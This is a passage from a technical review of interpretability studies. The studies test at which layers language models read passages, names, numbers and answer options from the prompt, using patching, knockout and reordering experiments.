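In the text tasks, skipping attention had about the same effect as shuffling the vectors. Accuracy often stayed near chance until a critical layer, then rose suddenly. On the capitals task, that layer ranged from 8 for Llama2-7B with freezing to 25 for Yi-6B with shuffling. The boundary between the two phases therefore depends heavily on the model and the manipulation.

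This view has the strongest support on the capitals task, which is the least like answering from a passage because the prompt supplies only a country's name and the model recalls the capital from training. SQuAD is much closer to the sample prompt. On SQuAD, only Llama2-7B stopped needing the earlier tokens, from a relative depth of about 0.8. Mistral-7B needed the earlier tokens to be processed normally until almost the last layer.

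The arithmetic results show why freezing and noise need separate interpretations. Freezing did no harm from halfway up, so the digits needed no more processing after that. But noise did harm until the top 10% of layers, which suggests that the last position kept reading the digits through most of the upper half. Freezing alone would have suggested that the model first gathered the digits and then processed them.

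Skipping attention reduced arithmetic accuracy to chance, whichever layer the skipping started from. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model has to keep attending because every token in a sum is critical. This can't be the whole explanation, because noise in the earlier tokens did no harm in the top few layers. The model no longer needed those tokens' contents there but still failed without attention, perhaps because it needed what the attention heads copy from the current token.

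The swap test used the capitals questions. The researchers replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt, choosing pairs of countries with the same number of tokens. When they did this in the lower layers, the model answered "Paris". When they did it in the top third, the model still answered "Rome", so by then it had copied the country's name to some other position. The swap alone can't show which one. But the noise test destroys every earlier position at once, and adding noise did no harm in about the same layers, so the last position must have held enough to produce the answer.

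### What upper layers add for later tokens

Csordás and colleagues approached the claim from the other direction, asking how much later tokens use what the upper layers add to a token's vector. They chose a point in the text, skipped one layer for all tokens up to that point, and measured the change in the tokens after it. The main test used Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions.

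Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. When Csordás and colleagues skipped the same layers for every token, the predictions changed about as much as they did for layers in the first half. The upper layers therefore matter, but mostly for the prediction at their own position. They recorded the largest effect across tokens and prompts rather than the average, so a rare large effect in those ten problems would have shown up.

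This test resembles freezing one layer at a time, and it has the same limitation. A later token's upper layers could still read what the lower layers wrote at an earlier position.

Residual erasure addresses that gap because it removes everything a token's vector holds after a given layer. For a basic maths question in Llama 3.1 8B, erasing any of the tokens changed the answer's probabilities by similar amounts up to the middle of the model, and by very little after that. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear, but erasing tokens in the second half of the model again had minimal effect. The 70B model showed the same pattern.

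These erasure results come from individual prompts, and each test erases only one token, so it can miss a fact that another token also holds. Noise affects all earlier tokens at once, which may partly explain why Llemma-7B seemed to depend on the digits for much longer.

The Qwen 3 models fit this pattern less well. In the erasure tests, they used the prompt's tokens through more of their layers than the Llama models did. Qwen 3 32B showed a different pattern from the others. Its lower layers seemed to process each token largely independently. Information began to move between tokens only at around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer moved most of it. The model may still gather information first and process it afterwards, but it gathers at a relative depth of about 0.63, by which point other models have mostly finished.

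### Whether harder questions use more layers

Csordás and colleagues also checked whether harder problems shift computation into higher layers, and found no such shift. They compared maths problems of different difficulty and factual questions with different numbers of steps, using 20 examples for each level.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated much of this work on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the layer where the model switches from mostly erasing features from the residual stream to strengthening them. In 35 of their 36 combinations of model and dataset, this happened at a relative depth between 0.56 and 0.75. The relative depth did not consistently increase in larger models, in models trained to write long chains of reasoning, or on harder tasks.

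Hu and colleagues' other measures put the boundary elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-32B on a test of everyday language understanding, the three measures gave 0.69, 0.95 and 0.97. For one 1.5B model, a single measure gave 0.75 on that test and 0.07 on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The measures describe how the residual stream changes and when the prediction settles, neither of which directly shows whether a layer is reading earlier tokens.

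In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) partly disagree with both studies. They used short family stories that require the model to combine two to ten relationships, such as "John has a sister named Elizabeth". The answer is always one token, which makes it easier to see what each layer does. They changed one relationship in a story and used activation patching to see when the information moved to later tokens.

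With longer chains, the models generally spread this movement over more layers, largely by starting it sooner. In the main set of stories, information left the changed word earlier, and on average it also reached the last position earlier. This counts against the idea that models use a fixed depth, but it gives little reason to think that ordinary models return to the story in their upper layers. By contrast, GPT-2 and Pythia models that the researchers had fine-tuned on the task started earlier and finished later with longer chains. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that blocking attention in the upper layers hardly affected questions about single facts, while two-step questions relied on those layers.

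### Evidence from methods that speed up models

If upper layers need little from the prompt, engineers can save time by skipping those layers for most prompt tokens. Several methods from 2026 do this, which tests the claim on newer models and much longer texts.

*RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026) includes a test that is close to freezing. The test ran the first 13 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers normally, then reused the vectors from the 13th layer in every higher layer for all but the last 4,096 tokens of the prompt. The model retrieved only 44.0% of the "needles" (facts planted in a long text) in the frozen part.

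They then replaced the frozen vectors with predictions. For each upper layer, a linear map estimated what the token's vector would have been from its vector after the first 13 layers alone. Retrieval rose to 93.7%. The information about the needles was therefore already in the vectors at a relative depth of 0.36, but the upper layers needed it in a different form. When freezing harms a model, as it did Mistral-7B on SQuAD, the cause may be this mismatch rather than information the model had not yet gathered.

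The comparison is also direct evidence that layers above that depth read from the early part of the prompt. The two versions differed only in what the upper layers could read there, yet one retrieved more than twice as many needles. The comparison doesn't show how far up the reading continued.

Measures of average performance would have missed this. On tokens that the model couldn't simply copy from earlier in the text, the frozen version's average prediction loss was only 0.019 lower than the other version's. Johnston and Smith explain that most tokens don't depend on distant text, so the average hides the damage to those that do. *Probe and Skip* (2026) reports that stopping attention updates for almost all context tokens in deep layers has little effect. This fits the freezing results, but as in those experiments, the context tokens can still be read.

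In *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding*, Jeon and colleagues (2026) went further and removed the prompt from the upper layers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on about 178,500 instruction-following examples. In each version, the layers above a cutoff could attend only to the tokens the model had generated and to a marker at the start of the text.

| Layers that can read the prompt | Average score on 11 benchmarks | Reasoning score |
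|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 51.4 | 57.8 |
| First 28 | 51.3 | 57.0 |
| First 24 | 51.2 | 58.0 |
| First 20 | 49.9 | 56.1 |
| First 16 | 45.4 | 44.0 |

The model performed almost as well when its top quarter of layers had no access to the prompt. It did much worse when the cutoff was moved down to the middle layers, especially in reasoning. In a separate test, the researchers gave the ready-made instruction model lighter training on questions about documents. With a cutoff at layer 24, it got 59.5% of answers exactly right on HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one document, compared with 60.8% for a model with the same training but no cutoff. With a cutoff at layer 16, it got 55.0%.

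This is good evidence that a model can work without reading the prompt in its later layers. It is weaker evidence that models normally work this way, because this model could have moved its reading into lower layers during the training.

Without the start marker, the version with a cutoff at layer 24 scored 49.1 instead of 51.2. The marker comes before all the text, so its vector can't contain anything about the prompt. Most of the loss therefore came from something other than missing information. Oh and colleagues attribute it to unstable attention, since earlier work had found that models use the first token as a stable place to put attention weight. The experiments that added noise or skipped attention also removed the normal first token, so they may exaggerate how much the upper layers need from the prompt.

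The upper layers still needed to read other tokens. When Oh and colleagues also stopped them from attending to generated tokens, the average score fell from 51.2 to 47.2. The broader claim therefore holds better for the prompt than for the model's own output.

### Knowing the task and reading the material

A prompt can specify what kind of answer a model should give and also supply the material for that answer. These two roles are easy to separate in translation. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) gave models five example translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. The examples indicate the task and the target language, and the new sentence is the material.

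They tested GPT-Neo 2.7B, BLOOM 3B, and the base and chat versions of Llama 7B. At a chosen layer and every layer above it, they blocked all tokens after the examples from attending to them. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

When the researchers blocked attention to the examples from a low layer onward, the models hardly translated at all. In the middle layers, starting the block later could add more than 20 points to the translation score. After that, the scores levelled off, and attention to the examples no longer helped. In both Llama models, this happened at about layer 18 of 32 for English to French and about layer 14 for French to English. GPT-Neo needed the examples until about layer 25 of 32. Changing the number of examples, which the researchers tried in two models, made little difference to where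 the scores levelled off.

Then they blocked attention to the whole input, including the sentence to translate, and left only the text that the model had already generated. All the models needed attention to the input up to a much higher layer. GPT-Neo and Llama never came close to their normal scores, however late the block began. Sia and colleagues conclude that the models had recognised the task by the middle layers but still needed to attend to the source sentence. Some of the drop may come from hiding the first token, as in the tests by Oh and colleagues, but the missing source sentence is the obvious cause, since a translator has to find the next part of it for every new word.

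Turning off attention in any single layer of Llama from about layer 20 upwards made little difference, but the model still needed access to the input in at least some of those layers.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found a similar division in questions with fixed options. They tested four models, including Llama3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, on prompts with four worked examples followed by a question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, with options A to D, and labelling film reviews as positive or negative. They used the tuned lens to track how the possible answers ranked at each layer.

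The valid options usually rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the model. The choice between them came later, and the leading option could change several times. In Pythia-6.9B, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer, regardless of the review.

They checked this with activation patching. They took the vector at the answer position while the model was labelling a review, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an exam question. When they did this in the lower layers, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. Above a transition point, it answered "positive" or "negative", even though every other position held the exam question. Once the answer position held a set of options, the upper layers didn't replace them with the options from the exam question.

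The patching test counted only which set the answer came from, so it can't show how the model chose within that set. The information for that choice could already have been in the vector at the answer position for the upper layers to process, as the broader view predicts, or the upper layers could have fetched it from the prompt. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) supports the second possibility for at least one kind of task, in which late layers copy a name from the prompt token by token.

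## The view that the answer position reads the source late

On this view, the answer position reads the evidence directly from the source text, mostly in the upper half of the model. Lower layers may prepare the evidence, but the answer position still has to retrieve it.

One reason to expect late reading is that the vectors of a passage placed before the question can't depend on the question. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, suggest that models therefore store facts in a form that later tokens can look up. The answer position can then retrieve a fact only after several layers have computed which one the question requires.

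### Reading a name through a window of layers

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues) tested the view on about the simplest task that needs a source, which is repeating a name from the prompt. The model was Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. One prompt states that Einstein is my friend and then asks for my friend's name. The test used five such templates and 100 names, half of them one token long and half two. An answer counted as a success if its first 12 tokens contained the name or another correct way to refer to the person, such as "Albert" for Einstein.

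An ordinary knockout can show that a band of layers is necessary, but not that it could do the job alone. The researchers therefore built a procedure that lets the answer position read the name in only one window of layers. For a window covering layers 17 to 24, it takes three runs:

1. Run the Einstein prompt through layer 16 and save the vector at the name.
2. Run a copy of the prompt with an unrelated token in place of the name. After layer 16, put the saved Einstein vector at that position. Continue through layer 24 and save the vector at the answer position.
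3. Run the copy again from the start, this time without the Einstein vector. After layer 24, replace the vector at the answer position with the saved one, and let the remaining 12 layers produce the answer.

The researchers also stopped the answer position from attending to the name's position outside the eight-layer window, and stopped all other tokens from attending to the name's position at any layer. If the model still answers "Einstein", the answer position must have read the name directly, within that window.

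They slid windows of 8, 10 and 12 layers up the model. Windows in the lower half never produced the name. Even a 12-layer window there leaves at least 18 later layers to use whatever the answer position has read, so a lack of later processing doesn't explain the failure. Windows in the upper half did produce the name, and the best of the wider ones came close to full success.

With 8-layer windows, success peaked around layer 20, fell sharply around layer 24 and partly recovered closer to the top. With 12-layer windows, it was highest near the top. The last 12-layer window covers layers 25 to 36, which excludes the layers around 20. The model therefore seems to have two groups of layers that can read the name, with a weaker stretch between them.

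He, Liu and colleagues found the same two groups in a knockout test that blocked attention to the name in eight layers at a time. Blocking caused few or no failures in the lower half of the layers and many in the upper half, with the most just past the middle and at the very top. Blocking the layers near 24 did almost no harm in four of the five templates.

The results of the two tests are slightly at odds. If either group alone can supply the name, the model should still produce it after losing the other group. But the window test covered easier cases. It used only one-token names and four of the templates, and it left out prompts on which the model gave a wrong name or garbled text once the other tokens could no longer attend to the name. The researchers found that those other tokens matter for copying a name exactly, even though they usually don't store it.

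Another result complicates the claim that the lower layers play no part. The researchers repeated the 10-layer test but let the layers outside the window attend to the name's position, which held the unrelated token. Success generally went up, especially for the deepest windows, and the collapse around layer 24 disappeared, although the competing word should have made the task harder. He, Liu and colleagues conclude that early attention to a position helps later layers read from it. Another possible explanation is that cutting so many links had made the answer position's vector abnormal, and restoring them brought it closer to normal, whatever the word was.

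These layers are directly comparable to those in METER, because Qwen3-4B also has 36 layers. The group around layer 20 is within what Li and colleagues call the shallow layers, and the weak stretch is at the boundary of those layers. Only the group near the top is wholly within the layers where, by their account, the model no longer reads the evidence.

### When influence leaves the source

Copying a name tests only retrieval. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied what happens when supplied information competes with an answer the model already favours. Their prompts pair an arithmetic problem with a wrong result attributed to a tool or user. For 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, the prompt might report 137. The reported number is the source, and the question is when it stops affecting the answer from its own position.

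They traced this in Llama-3.1-8B on 108 problems, which they chose because the model's behaviour differed between prompts. In the first run, the prompt reported the wrong answer that the model tends to give without help, and in the second, a different wrong number. They patched vectors from the second run into the first, either at the reported number or at the answer position, and measured the margin of the model's usual wrong answer over the right one. Without patching, this margin was 9.95 in the first run and 2.09 in the second.

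| Layer | Margin after patching the reported number | Margin after patching the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Between 2.16 and 2.37 | 9.97 |
| 23 | 4.76 | 9.07 |
| 26 | 8.26 | 6.78 |
| 31 | 9.65 | 3.36 |

Up to layer 17, patching the reported number worked almost as well as changing it in the prompt. Lower layers may have copied the original number elsewhere, but those copies did little to preserve its effect after the patch. Above layer 17, patching the reported number had less effect and patching the answer position had more. The two effects were equal at layer 25.25 of 32, or 79% of the model's depth. In Qwen3-8B, patching the reported number kept its full effect through layer 28, and the two effects were equal near layer 29 of 36, or 81%.

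At layer 26 of Llama, patching the source undid about a fifth of the difference between the two runs, and patching the answer position undid about two-fifths. These add up to less than the full difference, so tokens between the two positions may hold some of the information, although the effects of separate patches need not sum to the whole.

The crossing point also describes the margin rather than the final choice. Patching the answer position made the right answer overtake the usual wrong one on only 19% of the problems, typically around layer 30 or 31. The logit lens gives similarly late timing for the reported number. When the prompt reported the usual wrong answer, that answer's typical rank at the answer position rose from about 10,000th at layer 22 to nearly first at layer 32.

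Kawada and Kellis then used attention knockout to find the layers that read the number. When they stopped every later token from attending to it in Llama's layers 20 to 28, the average log probability of the reported answer fell from −0.58 to −2.01. With no number in the prompt, it was −2.90, so the block removed about 60% of the gain from including the number. Blocking attention to random tokens changed the log probability by only 0.005. This test does not isolate the answer position. When the researchers compared different sets of blocked tokens, the lower layers sometimes mattered more.

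Layers 20 to 28 of Llama span 62 to 88% of its depth, and the researchers tried the same relative band in seven models. Matching by relative depth mattered, because the log probability moved in the wrong direction when they used Llama's layer numbers in Qwen. They report that the block removed 39 to 71% of the number's effect.

The evidence that seven models share a band is weaker than that suggests. In Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, the reported number had too little effect to measure a loss. Three of the other five estimates were clearly different from zero. A figure for Qwen3-8B is also far outside the range, because the block lowered the log probability by 3.41 times as much as the number had raised it. Blocking a source can remove more than the source contributed only if it also disturbs something else, which is how Kawada and Kellis interpret the result.

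The reading also depended on the number's role in the prompt. When the researchers kept the number in the same place but described it as the answer to an unrelated problem, Llama's rate of adopting it fell from 85.7% to 33.1%. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, gave the unrelated number a larger boost than it gave the proposed answer.

A single reported number is an unusually easy source to use, because the answer position can copy it whole. A similar block had much less effect on systems of linear equations, where the answer was thirteen tokens long.

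### Following a pointer back to the passage

Patching can also show what the answer position holds before it has the answer. Prakash and colleagues used short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to output what one character believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that character couldn't know. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, got about 95% of these questions right when neither character could see the other.

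According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. The vector at "coffee" collects the IDs of Carla and the cup, alongside its own ID as the second drink. When the question is about Carla and the cup, the answer position receives copies of their IDs and uses them to find the matching drink. It first retrieves only that drink's ID. In a later step, it uses this ID to find "coffee" again and copies the word itself.

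The researchers call each of these steps a lookback and describe it using terms from computer memory. The answer position holds a pointer, which forms the attention query. The drink's position holds a matching address, which forms the key, and a payload, which the attention head copies.

To test this account, they patched the vector at the final colon. The original story and question had the answer "coffee", the second drink mentioned. Another story used different drinks and reversed the order of the characters and containers, so that its answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers took the colon's vector from the tea story and inserted it at the same layer in the coffee story. The output then depends on what the vector holds:

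- If it holds the word, the model should answer "tea".
- If it holds only the mark "first drink", later layers should fetch the first drink in the coffee story, which is "beer".
- If it holds neither, the answer should stay "coffee".

When the researchers patched a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". Above layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. "Beer" isn't the answer to either original prompt, so the patched vector can't simply have carried it over. The layers above the patch must have taken it from the coffee story. Similar patches at other positions gave the rest of the sequence:

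| Layers | Relative depth | What the vectors hold or do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | The characters and containers hold their own marks |
| 33 to 38 | 0.41 to 0.48 | The drink holds the marks of its character and container |
| 34 to 52 | 0.43 to 0.65 | The answer position holds the mark of the right drink |
| 52 to 56 | 0.65 to 0.70 | The answer position copies the drink's name |

This is re-reading in the strict sense because the answer position attends to the drink twice, first to identify which drink is needed and again nearly 20 layers later to retrieve the word. If the later step attends to a different drink, the answer changes.

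The sequence is also consistent with early gathering. By the middle of the model, the drink's vector already records who filled what, so the facts about each drink are combined before they are needed at the answer position. The content of the answer arrives later. The final fetch also spans layers on both sides of the 0.67 boundary that Li and colleagues set in METER, so whether it counts as deep depends on a layer or two.

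Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On BigToM, a less uniform set of stories, the 70B model held the pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because they could not run all the same tests on those stories. They also analysed only examples that the model answered correctly. When a model answers wrongly, it might fail at either step or not use lookbacks at all.

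Other researchers study the same problem under the name "entity binding", which is how a model keeps track of which things in a text belong together. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) states one hypothesis, that the model tags each pair with an ID and answers by matching the ID of the thing the question asks about. Order of mention could serve as this ID, but it works less well as the list grows.

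Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed this with lists of up to 20 groups. Their test resembles the one with the drinks. Suppose the original prompt says, in this order, that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. A second prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Ann loves. They patch the last token's vector from the second prompt into the first, and the model's answer shows what kind of pointer the vector held.

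| Answer after patching | Pointer in the vector |
|---|---|
| Jam | "The second group", where Ann stood in the other prompt |
| Ale | "Whatever goes with Ann" |
| Pie | A direct pointer to "pie", the other prompt's answer |

All three kinds of pointer mattered. In gemma-2-2b-it, position dominated when the relevant group was first or last in the list. For groups in the middle of a list of 20, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two pointers had more influence. The same mixture appeared across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

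In gemma-2-2b-it, which has 26 layers, the last token held this information in layers 16 to 18, at a relative depth of 0.62 to 0.69. "Jam" and "ale" are again answers to neither prompt, so later layers must have fetched them from the original list. The layer where fetching begins differed between models but was the same across tasks within each model. This suggests the timing is partly a fixed property of the model, at least for simple lookups.

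These conclusions depend on controlled prompts, which limits how far they apply. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which studies boxes whose contents change places, notes that its prompts use one-word objects and a single swap, and that the circuit it identifies may leave out backup components. Ordinary passages repeat facts, refer to them indirectly and seldom put them in matching sentences, so a model may have other ways to find an answer.

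### Why evidence has most effect above the middle

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use more natural passages and offer an explanation for the timing. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on passages from RAGTruth, a collection for studying unsupported claims in answers based on supplied text. For each passage, they made a second version with a fact changed, such as 2029 in place of 2024, and compared how likely the same response was after each version.

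For each layer, they isolated the part of the attention output that comes directly from the evidence tokens. In simplified form, for the position that predicts the next token:

$$B_\ell = \sum_h \sum_{j \in E} A_{h,\ell}(i,j)\, v_{h,\ell,j}\, W_h$$

Here $E$ is the set of evidence tokens, and $A$, $v$ and $W$ are the attention weights, value vectors and output matrix of each head $h$. Let $\Delta B_\ell$ be the difference in this quantity between the two versions of the passage, and $g_\ell$ the gradient of the token's log probability with respect to it. The change in log probability is then approximately

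$$\Delta \log p \approx \sum_\ell \lVert g_\ell \rVert \, \lVert \Delta B_\ell \rVert \cos\theta_\ell$$

where $\theta_\ell$ is the angle between the two vectors. A layer contributes a lot only if it brings in a clear difference between the two passages, the output is sensitive to that difference, and the two point in the same direction. If layers push in opposite directions, their contributions cancel.

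The difference $\lVert \Delta B_\ell \rVert$ was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, while the sensitivity $\lVert g_\ell \rVert$ fell. Suppose the difference is 0.1 in a low layer, 2 in a middle one and 4 near the top, and the sensitivity in those layers is 10, 3 and 0.5. With perfect alignment, each layer contributes the product of the two, which gives 1, 6 and 2. Chen and colleagues found such a peak in the middle-to-late layers of all three models. Both trends may arise because residual vectors tend to grow with depth, which makes a change of any given size matter less.

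This explains how attention to the evidence can continue with little effect. The layers near the top still bring in information that distinguishes 2024 from 2029, but it affects the output less there.

The approximation's size correlated at 0.85 to 0.88 with the exact changes caused by the evidence, and its sign was right for at least 94% of responses. When the researchers inserted only the direct evidence term from one version into the other, they recovered 86% to 94% of the full effect. Changes in attention to other, unchanged tokens recovered less than 2%.

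A separate test helps show when the evidence arrives. The researchers weakened the information the model carried into a layer at three depths and measured how far the supported fact's margin fell compared with a control.

| Model | 25% of depth | 50% of depth | 75% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 | 4.25 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.04 | 1.10 | 5.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 2.61 | 4.68 |

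Little of the support for the fact had reached the answer position a quarter of the way through the layers, but much of it had by three-quarters. In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of it arrived in the third quarter of the layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B a good part had arrived by the middle.

After the researchers removed the direct path from the evidence, only 10% to 17% of the responses that had originally stated a supported fact still did so. The researchers also restarted real responses from RAGTruth just before an unsupported claim. The models then chose the supported fact about 62% of the time with the path intact, and between 8% and 14% of the time without it. These results show that the models use the direct path, but the experiments did not compare layers.

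Removing a small part of the evidence contribution had little effect. On a set of factual choices, Qwen2.5-7B favored the supported token by a median margin of 8.23. Reducing the evidence contribution by a quarter lowered the margin to 7.90, and reducing it by half lowered it to 5.63. A three-quarters reduction lowered it to −0.57, meaning another token scored higher than the supported one. Removing the contribution completely changed the chosen token in 44% to 57% of cases across the three models, compared with 0% to 9% for text that wasn't evidence.

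Strengthening the evidence contribution also corrected some mistakes. When the researchers added it back at four times its normal strength just before an unsupported claim, the models chose the supported token in 32.5% of cases, up from none. Adding a random vector of the same size had this effect in 5% of cases. At least some of these errors therefore occurred partly because the signal from the evidence was too weak.

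The effect was smaller when the researchers kept the earlier part of the response fixed and removed only the direct term at the moment the model stated the fact. The model then stated a different fact in 31.6% of cases, compared with 1.7% for other text. This is clear evidence that the position predicting the fact reads the source directly. But in about two-thirds of cases the model still stated the same fact. It may have received the fact through other tokens, including words it had already written, or it may have favoured that fact even without the passage.

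Chen and colleagues also applied their method to few-shot prompts, and the results support Wang and colleagues' account. They kept the demonstrations the same but changed which label went with which class. Between 91% and 99% of the effect on the answer came directly from the label words, and 2% to 11% from the texts being labelled. So in the same three models, the answer position mainly read the label words when the prompt contained demonstrations, but read the evidence itself when it contained a passage. Neither these passage prompts nor those used by He, Kawada, Prakash, Gur-Arieh and their colleagues had answer options after the evidence, so the models had no option tokens in which to gather it first.

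## Whether the options or the answer position do the reading

The two views rest partly on tests of different tokens. METER's masking test stopped the options from attending to the evidence, while most of the experiments behind the late-reading view tested the answer position, in prompts without options. Both views could therefore be right about the tokens on which they were tested. Comparing the options with the answer position requires a prompt in which only one of them can attend to the passage.

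### Putting the options before the passage

Ok and Lee created such prompts by moving the passage, which usually comes first, to after the question and options. In the sample prompt, "A. cellar B. attic C. garage" would then come before the sentences about Nora's keys, so the causal mask would block attention from the options to those sentences, but not from the colon.

They tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families. The four-option questions came from the reading tests LogiQA (logic problems from the Chinese civil service exam), SciQ (science questions with a short supporting passage), and RACE-M and RACE-H (English exams from Chinese middle and high schools). The table gives average accuracy in percent.

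| Dataset | Passage first | Options first | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 39.1 | 32.9 | 6.1 |
| SciQ | 94.2 | 86.9 | 7.3 |
| RACE-M | 74.3 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| RACE-H | 69.5 | 48.8 | 20.7 |
| Average | 69.3 | 54.5 | 14.7 |

Ok and Lee point out that the loss is larger on the two RACE sets, which have longer passages. But length isn't the only difference between the datasets. On LogiQA the models did poorly even with the passage first, so they had little accuracy to lose. A model that knows some science can answer many SciQ questions without the passage. And RACE-H has longer passages than RACE-M but a smaller loss.

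The loss also depended on which option was right. It was 22.4 points when the answer was A and 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee suggest that the loss is smaller for D because D is closest to the passage. But D can't attend to the passage either, so a tendency to choose D when unsure might explain the difference just as well.

### Why the order matters

Models may do worse when the options come first because they see that order less often in training. If so, instruction tuning should widen the gap, since instruction data contains many prompts with the passage first. In nine pairs of models, the average gap was 14.7 points for the base versions and 14.1 for the instruction-tuned ones. Adding five worked examples with the options first raised accuracy in that order by only 3.1 points. These results make unfamiliar formatting an unlikely cause, but they don't rule out a larger role for pretraining,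 because both models in a pair share the same pretraining and five examples can't make up for it.

The models can still reproduce the options after processing the passage, so forgetting them can't be the reason. When Ok and Lee prompted the models to repeat each option word for word, they did so correctly 94.7% of the time with the options first and 93.5% with the passage first.

The remaining explanation was the causal mask, so Ok and Lee compared these models with others that let tokens attend in both directions. In the Flan-T5 models, where every token of the prompt can attend to every other, the average gap was only 2.3 points. BERT and similar models had almost no gap, but that result means little because they scored 21% to 24% on four-option questions, no better than guessing. A more useful comparison is Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates text by diffusion and lets tokens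 attend in both directions within a block. It scored about 78% with the options first, and its gap was 1.5 points in the instruction-tuned version and slightly negative in the base version. FalconMamba-7B, which processes text from left to right without attention, had a gap of more than 18 points. The cause therefore seems to be left-to-right processing in general.

Ok and Lee also state the argument formally. Let $C$, $Q$ and $O$ be the passage, question and options, and $h_O$ the vectors at the option tokens. With the options first,

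$$I(h_O; C \mid Q, O) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. In other words, to someone who already knows the question and the options, these vectors reveal nothing about the passage.

As Ok and Lee acknowledge, the equation limits the options' vectors but not the answer. A good enough comparison at the answer position could still find the right option. They argue that the comparison has to happen there, but the mask also lets the passage's tokens attend to the question and options, which now come before it. The vector for "attic" in the passage could encode that the question is about keys and that "attic" is one of the choices. The low accuracy suggests that models make little use of this route. The mask explains why their usual route fails, but training may help explain why they have no good substitute.

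### Blocking, patching and repeating the options

Ok and Lee tested the causal role of the options with three interventions. With the passage first, they blocked the options from attending to the passage in every layer. With the options first, they replaced the option vectors in the upper half of the layers with those from the passage-first prompt. In the third test, they repeated the options after the passage.

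On average, blocking lowered accuracy from 69.26% to 42.46%. Patching raised accuracy in the options-first order by 6.0 points, and repeating the options raised it by 8.2. Their results for individual models give these averages for each family:

| Family | Passage first | Passage first, options blocked | Options first | Options first, vectors patched | Options repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
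| Llama (6 models) | 64.5 | 51.9 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen (11 models) | 71.5 | 31.4 | 55.7 | 64.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma (4 models) | 70.3 | 58.8 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 67.1 |

In the Llama models, blocking the options did almost exactly as much harm as putting them first, and in the Gemma models it did slightly less. This is what one would expect if putting the options first does harm mainly by cutting them off from the passage.

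The Qwen models lost about 40 points when the block stopped the options from attending to the passage, and nine of the eleven fell to between 23% and 31%, close to guessing. But the same models averaged 55.7% with the options first, when the options can't attend to the passage either. The block must therefore have disrupted something else in these models as well, so the overall drop of 26.8 points is a poor estimate of how much the options' attention to the passage contributes. In their text, Ok and Lee report similar losses for all three families, between 25 and 28 points, which doesn't match their results for individual models.

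Patching worked well in most of the Qwen models. In Qwen3-4B, the main model in METER, it raised accuracy from 61.4% to 78.0%, close to the 79.5% the model reached with the passage first. The option vectors in the upper half of the layers therefore contained most of what the model needed from the passage. Patching did not help the Llama models on average, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 5.6 points. Repeating the options raised the Llama models' accuracy by 7.7 points, so they too benefit when the options can attend to the passage. Patching may not have helped them because the vectors came from a prompt with a different order.

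Repeating the options is the most natural test because it doesn't interfere with the model's computations. The second copy can attend to the passage normally. Every model family improved, but the repetition recovered only a little over half of the average loss.

None of these tests shows at what depth the options read the passage. The block covered every layer, and the patch covered the whole upper half, so the inserted vectors also included anything the options had read from the passage in those layers. METER's masking test, which separated the first 24 layers of Qwen3-4B from the rest, is more direct evidence about depth.

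### Copying and matching

These results raise a puzzle. With the options first, the answer position can still attend to the passage in every layer, including the upper ones in which other studies found that it reads names and numbers from the source. Yet Ok and Lee report that accuracy in this order was nearly the same as with no passage at all. They give exact figures for several further models:

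| Model | No passage | Options first | Passage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalconMamba-7B, instruction-tuned | 57.1 | 55.2 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, on LogiQA only | 47.0 | 46.7 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.4 | 75.5 | 87.4 |
| Dream-7B, instruction-tuned | 61.5 | 78.1 | 79.6 |

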